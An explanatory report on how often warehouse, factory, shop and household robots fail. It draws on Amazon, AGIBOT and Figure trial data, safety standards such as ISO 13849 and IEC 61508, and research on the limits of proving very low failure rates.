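Hudson and colleagues compared the two planners by randomly assigning each of 922 pods at one robot to one of them. The older planner averaged 308 stows an hour and the newer one 326, a gain of 6%. Both rates are well above the March average, so the test may not represent everyday work. They report no defect counts for the test. At eight items per pod and the usual damage rate, the newer planner's 227 pods would have included only about five damaged items, so even a doubling of the damage rate could have gone unnoticed.

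The robot's handling of the elastic bands involves the same trade-off. In 4.8% of attempts, the bands didn't open fully but the robot went ahead anyway. Most of the cycle is over by then, and trying the insertion takes only another one to four seconds. The robot could stow at most a quarter of an item in that time, while the insertion has a 60% chance of stowing a whole one, so going ahead clearly improves throughput. But a caught band can fling the item back out, and incomplete opening caused about 716 drops, or 19% of the total. These attempts ended in a drop 15% of the time, compared with about 3% for the rest. Giving up every time would have prevented those drops but also lost about 2,900 successful stows. Hudson and colleagues say the behavior must change before the system grows, and are developing a model to decide when to abort.

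### How items get damaged

Fewer drops would also mean less damage. Items hitting the floor are the most common cause, at more than 25% of damage cases, though only about one drop in 60 causes damage. In another 14% of cases, the robot damages a book while inserting it, for example when the pages catch on a neighboring item and fold back. Crushing a light box in the gripper accounts for 10%, and hitting items with the plank for 6%. The other 45% or so have various less common causes.

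Crushing looks much easier to prevent than damage to books. The robot grips every item with the same force, 80 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8 kg object. Most of the crushed items were very light, so a gentler grip would have held them. With books, a very small overlap with the next item is enough to fold a page, so Hudson and colleagues suggest giving books wider margins or their own insertion method.

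Amazon says publicly that the robot senses how much force it is applying and "can stop short of doing any damage." That is true of most attempts, but force sensing does little to protect an item that is already falling or a page that bends with little resistance.

### Robots and people

Human stowers on the same floor averaged 243 items an hour in March 2025, so the robots were about 8% slower. Inbound Logistics' *Enter*, a trade magazine article, describes the robot as slightly faster than the average person. The article may refer to a later version, but the measured comparison is better evidence. People stow small items quickly and large ones more slowly, and they lose time crouching or climbing a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster and wouldn't need the ladders.

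The paper on Amazon's stowing robot doesn't report how often people drop or damage items, so it is unclear whether the robot adds damage when it takes over the work. The robot damages one item for every 352 it stows. If people damage one in 1,000, the robot damages nearly three times as many, and if they damage one in 200, it damages fewer. Amazon says that an AI system for spotting damaged products is three times as effective as manual checks, but that figure doesn't show how often people damage items while stowing them.

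The difference could matter a great deal at Amazon's scale. The company designed the robot to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse. If robots took over that share of the 14 billion stows done by hand each year, they would damage about 32 million items and drop nearly 500 million at these rates.

Injury data are also missing, both for people working near the robots and for the ladder accidents that the robots might prevent. Even if nobody had been hurt during the 500,000 stows, the injury rate could still be as high as one in 167,000 stows by the rule of three. At that rate, a robot running 20 hours a day would cause about one injury every five weeks.

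### Amazon's picking robots

Other Amazon robots take items out of storage, and some of their failures also do more harm than others. According to *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), a failed pick does little harm if the item is undamaged and still in its tote, because the robot can try again, but a dropped item may obstruct another robot or need a person to remove it. From a test of about 17,000 picks, the researchers estimate that their new method could reduce drops by 41% but accidental picks of several items by only 2%. The method in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reduced failed package picks by 20% over more than two million picks. Harm would also fall by 20% only if the harmful failures fell as much as the rest.

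The closest comparison is Amazon's picking robot, which Park, Kulick and colleagues built to take requested items out of the same kind of fabric pod (*Vulcan Pick*). Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives its results for January to March 2025. The robot received 6,561 requests, tried to extract the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690. It therefore succeeded in 90.9% of its extraction attempts, but fulfilled only 71.5% of all requests.

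Most of the difference comes from the 19.4% of requests that the system handed to people before extraction, because it couldn't deal with the bands or find a safe way to grip the item. Declining a doubtful pick protects the merchandise, but a mobile robot then has to carry the whole pod to a human worker, and these extra trips can add to congestion on the warehouse floor. The researchers therefore want to screen requests more accurately before sending a pod to the robot.

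## How conditions change the failure rate of factory, shop and home robots

Amazon's counts all come from robots doing one job in buildings arranged for that job. Two makers of humanoid robots, AGIBOT in Shanghai and Figure in California, have tested theirs in more varied places. AGIBOT's robots tested tablets in a factory and later staffed a convenience store for a day. Figure's robots loaded car parts at a BMW plant, and a newer model made beds in rented homes. The factory results look far better than the others, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the setting.

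### AGIBOT on a tablet line

AGIBOT's G2 robot has a torso and arms on a wheeled base. At electronics manufacturer Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, it takes tablets off a conveyor, puts them into test machines, and separates the good ones from the defective. In an eight-hour run in April 2026, it completed 2,283 tasks with no errors, at a stated pace of 310 an hour, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026).

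By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or one in about 760 tasks. At 310 tasks an hour, the robot would then fail about once every two and a half hours. So even after a shift with no failures, a factory manager can't tell whether someone needs to stand by.

In June, AGIBOT ran several robots at the same factory for six days. AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours, with a success rate of 99.99%. That implies about six failures, or between four and nine allowing for rounding. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, a single robot doing 310 tasks an hour would fail about every 32 hours. But the robots together did about 1,000 tasks an hour, so the line would have had a failure about every ten hours, or about one per working day.

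The number of failures also depends on what AGIBOT counted. It gives the line's output as 17,625, and *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (紫牛新闻, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, applies the 99.99% success rate to that smaller number, which would mean about two failures. The first day's results also fit the smaller number better. *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播* (高, 2026) reported 3,086 operations that day, all successful, which is close to a sixth of 17,625. AGIBOT may therefore have scored whole tablets, each of which goes through about four tests.

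The June run is much stronger evidence of reliability than the April run, even though the success rate fell from 100% to 99.99%. A robot that fails once in 10,000 tasks has an 80% chance of completing April's 2,283 tasks without a failure, so the drop doesn't mean that the robots got worse. With six failures in 64,828 independent tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate in June is 0.018%, about a seventh of the bound from April.

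At least one June failure began outside the robot. The Shanghai news site 上观新闻, in *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026), reports that a communication fault kept a test machine from closing its door. Two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to separate them. The robot reported the fault, worked at another station, and came back about two minutes later, so the line lost little production. A longer stoppage would reduce output more, because the dozens of people who work before and after the robots on the line would have to wait.

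Eight robots were on the line in June, and AGIBOT planned to have 100 on production lines by the third quarter of 2026. At June's pace and a 99.99% success rate per task, 100 robots would together fail about 1.3 times an hour.

### A day in a convenience store

On November 2 and 3, 2026, six G2 robots staffed an open shop in Shanghai for 24 hours. AGIBOT reported 1,730 completed tasks (Gasgoo, *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test*, 2026). The robots served or greeted customers 683 times, fetched or delivered 369 orders, checked or restocked shelves 277 times, made 147 coffees, cleared tables 128 times and served 126 hot meals. Greetings make up 39.5% of the total and are hard to compare with handling goods, as *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) points out.

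AGIBOT treated a 24-hour convenience store shift as a probation period, and two of the six robots didn't pass. The shelf robot seldom started work by itself and couldn't keep up with the pace of the shop. During the night shift, the table-cleaning robot came across a full trash can, strayed from its route and ran outside, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

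The cleaning robot also mistook a customer's food for trash and threw it away, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026). Among the robots that passed, the hot-food robot occasionally dropped a corn cob, and the delivery robot handed over a bottle of cola too roughly.

How much people helped the robots is unclear. The robots had no human shop manager overnight, but technical experts took part in the broadcast as "mentors". Technicians also said they had given the delivery robot a timed-inspection function after noticing that it idled. AGIBOT's Ren Guanghui told Gasgoo that the company tracked success rates, human takeovers and recovery times, but Łysoń notes that AGIBOT has not presented full data on interventions or downtime. The robots may also have needed charging breaks.

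Calculating a success rate from the 1,730 completed tasks requires the number of attempts, which could be about 1,750 at a 99% success rate or about 2,160 at 80%. The shelf robot's main fault was that it didn't attempt enough tasks. Measuring that would also require a count of how often a shelf needed filling. Completed tasks can also include harmful ones. If the cleaning robot cleared a table by throwing out somebody's lunch, AGIBOT may have counted that among the 128 successes.

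The shop robots also worked more slowly, averaging 12 completed tasks per robot per hour, compared with about 127 on the tablet line. With the same failure rate per task, a shop robot would fail about a tenth as often per hour as a factory robot. But a robot that got loose on a Shanghai street at night could do much more damage than one that stacked two tablets together. Moving a robot to a new setting changes the failure probability p, the harmful fraction h and the severity S.

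### Figure at BMW and in 30 homes

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the Figure 02 robot placed three sheet-metal parts on a fixture in each cycle, and industrial robots then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift and to have no human interventions. The post gives no measured result for either target, although it reports that Figure logged every intervention.

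Ninety thousand parts make 30,000 three-part cycles. At a success rate of exactly 99%, the robot would have misloaded 300 cycles, or about one every four hours. A ten-hour shift had about 240 cycles, so the robot could misload at most two and still meet the 99% target. A robot with a 99% success rate would meet it in only 57% of shifts. To meet it in 99 shifts out of 100, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.8%. These figures are calculated from the target, and the robot's actual success rate could have been higher or lower.

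Figure did publish a measured success rate for Helix 2.5, the neural network it tested on its newer Figure 03 robot in September 2026. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and run the robot there without new training. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that the robot succeeded in 94 of 140 attempts at making a bed, 87 of 140 at folding towels, and 56 of 140 at tidying up toys.

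Figure had trained the robot on these three jobs, but not in the test homes or with the test objects. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot passed only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys, or folded all four towels and put them in a basket. A single safety intervention made the whole attempt a failure. If each toy were an independent attempt, a 40% success rate for the whole room would correspond to about 94% per toy. So the gap between 56% at home and 99.99% in a factory comes partly from the size of the task.

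Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* gives other reasons why homes are harder than more structured commercial work. Objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape. But unfamiliar surroundings may not be the main problem. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often in 30 new homes as an earlier network, Helix 02, did on the same tasks at a single site where Figure had collected training data. Helix 2.5 also used half as much task-specific data. Because the two networks differ, the comparison can't isolate the effect of a new home.

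Tony Zhao, head of the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. His company reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes. As 极客公园 notes, each attempt involved one garment, so the result isn't directly comparable with a result for four towels. Zhao's general point is still right, since a household would have to deal with 183 failures in 420 jobs. The published totals don't separate failures where the robot ran out of time from those where a person had to step in for safety, so they can't be used to estimate harm.

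### The failure rate as a weighted sum

A robot's overall failure rate is an average over its operating conditions, weighted by how often it works in each:

**p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ**

Here wᵢ is the share of attempts made under condition i, and pᵢ is the failure probability under that condition. The shares add up to one.

Take the household robot again, with its 500 manipulations a day and 99.9% success rate. Suppose that low sunlight shines into its camera during 1% of its attempts, and that it fails 8% of those attempts but only one in 5,000 of the others.

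| Condition | Share of attempts | Failure probability | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in the camera | 1% | 8% | 146 |
| All other light | 99% | 0.02% | 36 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 182 |

Low sun affects one attempt in 100 but causes 80% of the failures. Halving the failure rate in low sun would prevent 73 failures a year, compared with 18 from halving it in all other light. Engineers testing the robot in a laboratory without windows would measure a success rate of 99.98% and never see the failures caused by low sun.

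In a house with large west-facing windows, low sun might affect 5% of attempts. The same robot running the same software would then fail 0.42% of the time, or about 765 times a year, which is four times as often as before. Driverless cars' crash rates differ between cities partly for the same reason.

The weights are shares of attempts, which can differ from shares of time. If the owner always runs the robot at breakfast, when the sun is low, 1% of the day could contain 10% of the attempts. Calculating expected harm also requires a separate h and S for each condition. A dropped pan is more likely to hurt someone at breakfast, when the family is in the kitchen, than in the middle of the night.

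### Moving a rate to a new site

The weighted sum can be used to adapt test results to another site. The tester sorts the attempts by condition and calculates the failure rate for each condition. Someone then measures how often each condition occurs at the new site, which may require only a camera or a sales log. Multiplying each condition's failure rate by that condition's share at the new site and adding the products gives the expected overall failure rate there.

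Figure's household test can serve as an example. It gave beds, towels and toys equal weight. A family might want the toys picked up twice a day, one bed made every day, and two batches of towels folded a week. Toys would then make up 14 of the 23 weekly jobs, beds seven and towels two:

**(14 × 40.0% + 7 × 67.1% + 2 × 62.1%) / 23 ≈ 50%**

A guesthouse that has no toys and needs as many beds made as batches of towels folded would get 65%. Neither customer should expect exactly the published 56%. The family's estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points if the trials are independent. The margin is probably wider in practice, because trials in the same home are correlated.

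The same method can correct for a test that is deliberately hard. In AGIBOT's shop, people moved chewing gum to the wrong shelves, blocked aisles with boxes, and shook a container while a robot tried to pick up food. If AGIBOT published failures for each of these situations, a shop owner could give those situations less weight. The method also makes it useful to test rare conditions more often than they occur. In 3,000 ordinary attempts, the household robot would face low sun about 30 times and fail two or three times, which is too few for a precise estimate. A tester who shines a lamp into the camera 300 times would see about 24 failures, and could then give that condition its proper weight of 1%.

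Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same at the new site. If "beds" includes a low double bed in the test and a bunk bed in the new home, the estimate will be wrong. Finer categories help, but each has fewer trials. Splitting Figure's 420 trials into 20 equal categories would leave 21 per category.

Conditions that never appeared in the test are a worse problem, because they have no measured failure rate. The full trash can in the Shanghai shop is an example, since nothing on a tablet line resembles it. Suppose a robot fails once in 10,000 attempts under familiar conditions, and 2% of attempts at the new site involve something new. The robot might handle all or none of these, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%. Another million attempts in the old factory would not narrow that range. The 2% is also a guess, because nobody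 can measure how often a situation occurs before thinking of it.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, helps a little with new conditions at the same site. It estimates the chance that the next attempt brings a new situation by dividing the number of situations seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If a log of 10,000 attempts contains 30 such situations, the chance is about 0.3%. But this assumes that future attempts come from the same mixture of conditions as the log, and moving to another site can easily change that mixture.

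Figure's tests in 30 homes are better evidence about other homes than 420 trials in a single home would be. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded at least once in each home. If the homes were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of homes where the robot always fails would be 9.5%, as with the 30 camera mountings. But homes that a company can rent may be tidier than homes that people live in. The article suggests that the test may not have included problems such as Lego bricks on the carpet and charging cables stuck in the sofa.

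### The case for field runs

The makers argue for testing robots at work because a real site produces conditions nobody would think to test. AGIBOT points out that production lines don't pause for robots, materials shift, and each step has to fit the next. The stuck test-machine door supports this argument, because a laboratory test of the robot's arm alone could not have revealed it. Conditions at a real site also occur in their natural proportions, so the overall failure rate needs no reweighting as long as the robot stays there and the site doesn't change.

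AGIBOT also broadcast its runs live, which makes failures harder to hide. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told reporters, "I hope every problem shows up during the livestream" (English version in Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*). He said that more than 100 days of regular operation had revealed about 60 problems, which the engineers had fixed. Some robots had bumped into each other after sensor errors, and others had lost track of their position when their surroundings changed.

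Those 100 days are probably more informative than either livestream, but AGIBOT has published a success rate only for the livestreams. They lasted eight hours in April and six days in June, and the company chose when to hold them. Fixing problems along the way improves the robots, but it also means that early failures no longer describe the current system, and the fixes can introduce new faults. A buyer would want to know the number of attempts, failures and interventions since the last major change.

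In BMW's press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka writes that the company's pilot showed humanoid robots can "safely perform precise, repeatable work steps" in real production, but the release gives no injury count. Even if the robot hurt nobody in 1,250 hours, the injury rate could be as high as one in 417 hours, or about one every eight weeks at Figure's schedule of five ten-hour shifts a week. The pilot is reasonable evidence that the robot can do the job, but it was much too short to show that injuries are rare.

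It also covered only one job. BMW's next project uses the newer Figure 03 to sort parts from mixed containers into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The robot, objects and movements all differ from those in the welding shop, so the 30,000 earlier cycles can't provide a failure rate for the new work, even though both jobs are in the same plant.

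## How safety standards set failure rates for machines

A trial long enough to show that a robot rarely injures anyone is usually impractical. Safety engineers therefore add a separate mechanism to prevent harm when a factory arm moves dangerously, rather than trying to prove that it never will. They limit how often this mechanism, called a safety function, may fail. A typical example is the protective stop, which halts the arm when a sensor detects someone too close.

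### From a hazard to a failure rate

In a hypothetical robot cell, an arm stacks crates behind a fence, and a worker walks in through an opening to clear jams. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams, covers the opening. When someone breaks a beam, a safety controller opens two contactors, which are heavy switches wired one after the other, so either one alone can cut power to the motors.

The engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a list of the ways the cell could hurt someone. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains how to do this under ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety controls of machines. Designers first remove whatever hazards they can by changing the machine. For each remaining hazard that the controls must deal with, they ask whether the injury could be irreversible, whether someone is often in the danger zone (for example,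 more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether that person could get out of the way. The answers are rough measures of severity, exposure and harmful fraction.

The answers are fed into a decision tree called the risk graph, which gives a required performance level from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). A blow from this arm could kill, and the worker goes in often but can usually step out of the way, so the stop needs level d. If the arm moved too fast to dodge, the stop would need level e.

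The engineers then do a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would cause.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Reports a person who isn't there | Arm stops needlessly | No |
| Light curtain | Misses a broken beam | Arm keeps moving | Yes |
| Controller | Freezes with its outputs off | Arm stops needlessly | No |
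| Controller | Freezes with its outputs on | Arm keeps moving | Yes |
| One contactor | Sticks open | Arm won't start | No |
| One contactor | Welds shut | Other contactor still cuts the power | Only if both weld |

Only dangerous failures count toward the limit. Needless stops just waste time, although workers who get tired of them may be tempted to disable the curtain.

A fault tree instead works backward from the accident to its causes. Here the top event is "the arm keeps moving after someone enters." Any one of several causes is enough to produce it, so engineers join them with an OR gate and add their rates. They join the two contactor failures with an AND gate, because both contactors must fail.

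Suppose each contactor welds shut once in a million hours and the factory tests them every 1,000 hours. One of the two welds at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and stays that way for 500 hours on average before a test reveals it. The chance that the other welds in that time is 500 × 10⁻⁶, so both are welded at a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour. But if 2% of welds come from a surge that hits both contactors at once, that adds 2 × 10⁻⁸. With invented rates for the other parts, the tree gives:

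| Cause | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Curtain misses a broken beam | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Controller leaves its outputs on | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both contactors weld separately | 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both contactors weld in one surge | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | about 10⁻⁷ |

With a single contactor, the total would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or eleven times as high.

The total for this cell is calculated from the failure rates of its parts, not measured over ten million hours of operation. In practice, designers take these rates from manufacturers' data sheets or, failing that, from databases. ISO 13849 handles failures that share a cause more crudely. Hauke and colleagues explain that for designs with a second channel or automatic self-tests, designers score their countermeasures against such failures and need at least 65 points out of 100.

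### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508 is a more general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a company has met its duty under English law to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

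Each level has two limits, and which one applies depends on how often the safety function must act to prevent harm. Each such occasion is called a demand. Guides from the equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs list the limits, and Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at one demand a year. The last column gives the matching ISO 13849 levels from Hauke and colleagues.

| Level | Failure probability per demand (up to one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) | Performance level |
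|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

Performance level a, which covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, has no matching SIL. The boundary between levels b and c is 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The emergency shutdown of a chemical plant may wait years for a demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the calculation for such rarely used functions:

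**required failure probability per demand = tolerable accident rate / demand rate**

If the plant needs its shutdown once in five years and its owners will tolerate one accident in 1,000 years, the shutdown can fail on at most one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. A broken shutdown valve can go unnoticed until the next test, so testing matters as much as the quality of the valve. If a valve has λ dangerous failures per hour and is tested every T hours, its average probability of failure per demand is about λT/2. A valve that fails dangerously once in a million hours and is tested yearly has a 0.44% chance of failing on each demand. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.04%.

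A protective stop in a busy cell gets its next demand within hours, usually long before anyone tests it. Nearly every dangerous failure therefore exposes somebody to a hazard, unless the system's own diagnostics catch it first, so standards limit the failure rate per hour for frequently used functions. The per-demand and per-hour scales match at about one demand a year because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. At that frequency, a function that fails on one demand in 100 fails to act about once a century, as does one with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

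### What the robot standard requires

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, applies these levels to particular functions. Its 2011 edition required level d for nearly all of them, along with a design that keeps working after any single fault. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition sets a default for each function. A protective stop needs level d or SIL 2, as does the function that keeps an arm below 250 mm a second in reduced-speed operation. An emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button, needs only level c or SIL 1, presumably because it backs up the automatic protections. Designers can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only level b.

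The new edition may also let manufacturers drop the duplicated hardware design if they keep dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft.

Real robots have rates in this range. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour for each safety function, and Doosan Robotics' *Safety-Rated Stop Function* lists 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for a protective stop. At Doosan's rate, the stop would fail dangerously about once in 290 years on one robot running continuously, and about 34 times a year across a fleet of 10,000. These figures cover only the robot, so anyone who connects a light curtain must add the curtain's failure rate.

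Universal Robots defines the safe state as a stop with the motor power removed. That works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot would fall over.

The European Union recognized ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) in September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robots meet the EU's safety requirements on the points the standard covers. But the standard applies only to workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults. That leaves out AGIBOT's convenience store and the homes where Figure tested its robot. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have not kept pace with the technology.

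### Why the number of demands matters

Suppose an arm makes 260 attempts an hour, about the pace of Amazon's stowing robot, and 0.1% of them become hazardous unless something stops the arm. In a year of continuous running, that adds up to about 2,300 demands to stop the arm.

A learned monitor is a neural network that watches the camera images for danger. If it decides when to stop the arm and misses 1% of the hazards, about 23 a year get through. A hardware stop that fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would fail about 0.0009 times a year, or once in 1,100 years. One such failure can let several hazards through. If nobody noticed the broken stop for a day, about six would get through, so the average would be about 0.005 hazards a year, still several thousand times fewer than with the monitor.

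A 1% miss rate would be fine for a function that must act once in ten years, since it would miss a hazard about once in 1,000 years. For the busy arm, the monitor could miss no more than one hazard in 2.6 million if it is to match the hardware's rate of 0.0009 failures a year. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 7.8 million hazards without a miss, and a single arm would need 3,400 years to encounter that many. Engineers could test much faster by staging hazards or replaying recordings, but they would still need millions of different hazards.

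If the arm works twice as fast and the same share of its attempts are hazardous, the monitor misses 46 hazards a year, but the hardware stop still breaks only about 0.0009 times a year, provided the extra use doesn't wear it out.

The monitor and the hardware often work in sequence, with the monitor detecting the hazard and the hardware then cutting the power. In that case, their failures add up to slightly more than 23 a year. A company could truthfully advertise a SIL 2 stop on this robot, but the rating would cover only what happens after the monitor detects the hazard.

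### Random failures and systematic misses

A contactor works until it welds shut at an unpredictable moment, and replacing it restores the original failure rate. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. A systematic fault, such as a programming error or an undersized part, is there from the start. ISO 13849 calculates a rate only for random failures. It addresses systematic faults by requiring precautions in design, programming and testing, which become stricter at higher performance levels.

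Software failures look random even though software never wears out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, but its surroundings supply the inputs in an unpredictable order. Its failures per hour therefore rise with the number of inputs it receives per hour, just as a robot's rise with the number of attempts it makes per hour.

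A learned monitor behaves much the same way. Suppose it detects everyone who is standing but no one who is kneeling. If kneeling people account for 1% of the hazards, it misses about 23 hazards a year. In a factory where people kneel ten times as often, it would miss about 230. Replacing it with a fresh copy or running two copies side by side would not help, because every copy misses the same people. The AND gate used for the contactors would therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate of two copies. Two different models would probably help, but they may both fail on some of the same images.

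Some misses also depend on camera noise or exactly when the picture was taken, and a second picture may catch those. Once engineers have fixed a systematic fault, such as the problem with kneeling people, they can apply the fix to every robot, whereas contactors will continue to weld shut.

### A billion hours without a failure

Passenger aircraft have a much stricter limit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, though the requirement formally excludes software faults. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but they ask whether anyone can show that flight software meets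 it.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a system by running it until it fails. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

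A test without any failures doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Reaching the same confidence about the next billion hours takes a billion hours without a failure. An observer who already strongly believed the machine was reliable could reach that confidence sooner, but most of it would come from the initial belief.

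A robot's protective stop is easier to test. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour takes 30 million hours without one, which 10,000 robots running continuously would accumulate in about four months. The same fleet would need 34 years to support a rate of 10⁻⁹. Driverless cars similarly need to cover a very large number of miles to support a low failure rate.

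Programmers fix the errors that testing reveals, so they might be able to predict a program's later failure rate from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first bug was removed and 0.08% after the sixth. But a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The later bugs take so long to find because they rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault.

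Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version runs once a second and fails independently once in a million runs, two versions fail together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be up to about 10⁻² an hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that coincident failures were much more common than independence would predict. To rule out such failures in a real system, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program.

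The argument doesn't cover systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day could be tested to the aircraft standard in 1.3 years, if each test takes a tenth of a second. An aircraft's controls and a robot's monitor receive far too many inputs for this exception to apply.

These papers do not rule out extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only because many switches had been in use for a long time.

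### What certification relies on instead

Certifiers mostly check how developers worked. The aviation industry's DO-178B guidelines took this approach to software, and IEC 61508 recommends stricter practices at each higher integrity level. IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, although another part of the standard says that extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

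Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, review 20 years of debate about this approach. They had earlier described DO-178B as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that software met it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification." Some readers called that a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini agree that good practices are a reasonable way to get good software, but there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. Users of IEC 61508 couldn't agree on what reliability someone could claim after following it.

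A development method's past successes give limited assurance about its next system. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini assumed that a method had succeeded in all n of its earlier projects and that nothing else was known about it. The probability that it succeeds next time is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system falls short. Mathematical proofs can give much stronger assurance. They may contain errors, though computer checking has made this much less of a worry. They also apply only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and computer checking can't correct a wrong description. If the description assumes that people always stand, even a flawless proof about a robot's controller doesn't cover someone who is sitting or lying down.

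Critics of the two papers have drawn opposite conclusions. Some respected engineers oppose putting probabilities on design faults because they think it is infeasible and invites self-deception, and they want better engineering practices instead. Others have defended DO-178B on the grounds that testing to 10⁻⁹ is impossible, so regulators can't reasonably demand proof of it.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. To choose between two sets of practices, a regulator still has to ask which makes accidents less frequent. That seems right, although it doesn't tell the regulator where to get the numbers. They also deny having set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate. For example, faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but engineers then have to worry about whether the simulator and automatic scoring are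 correct.

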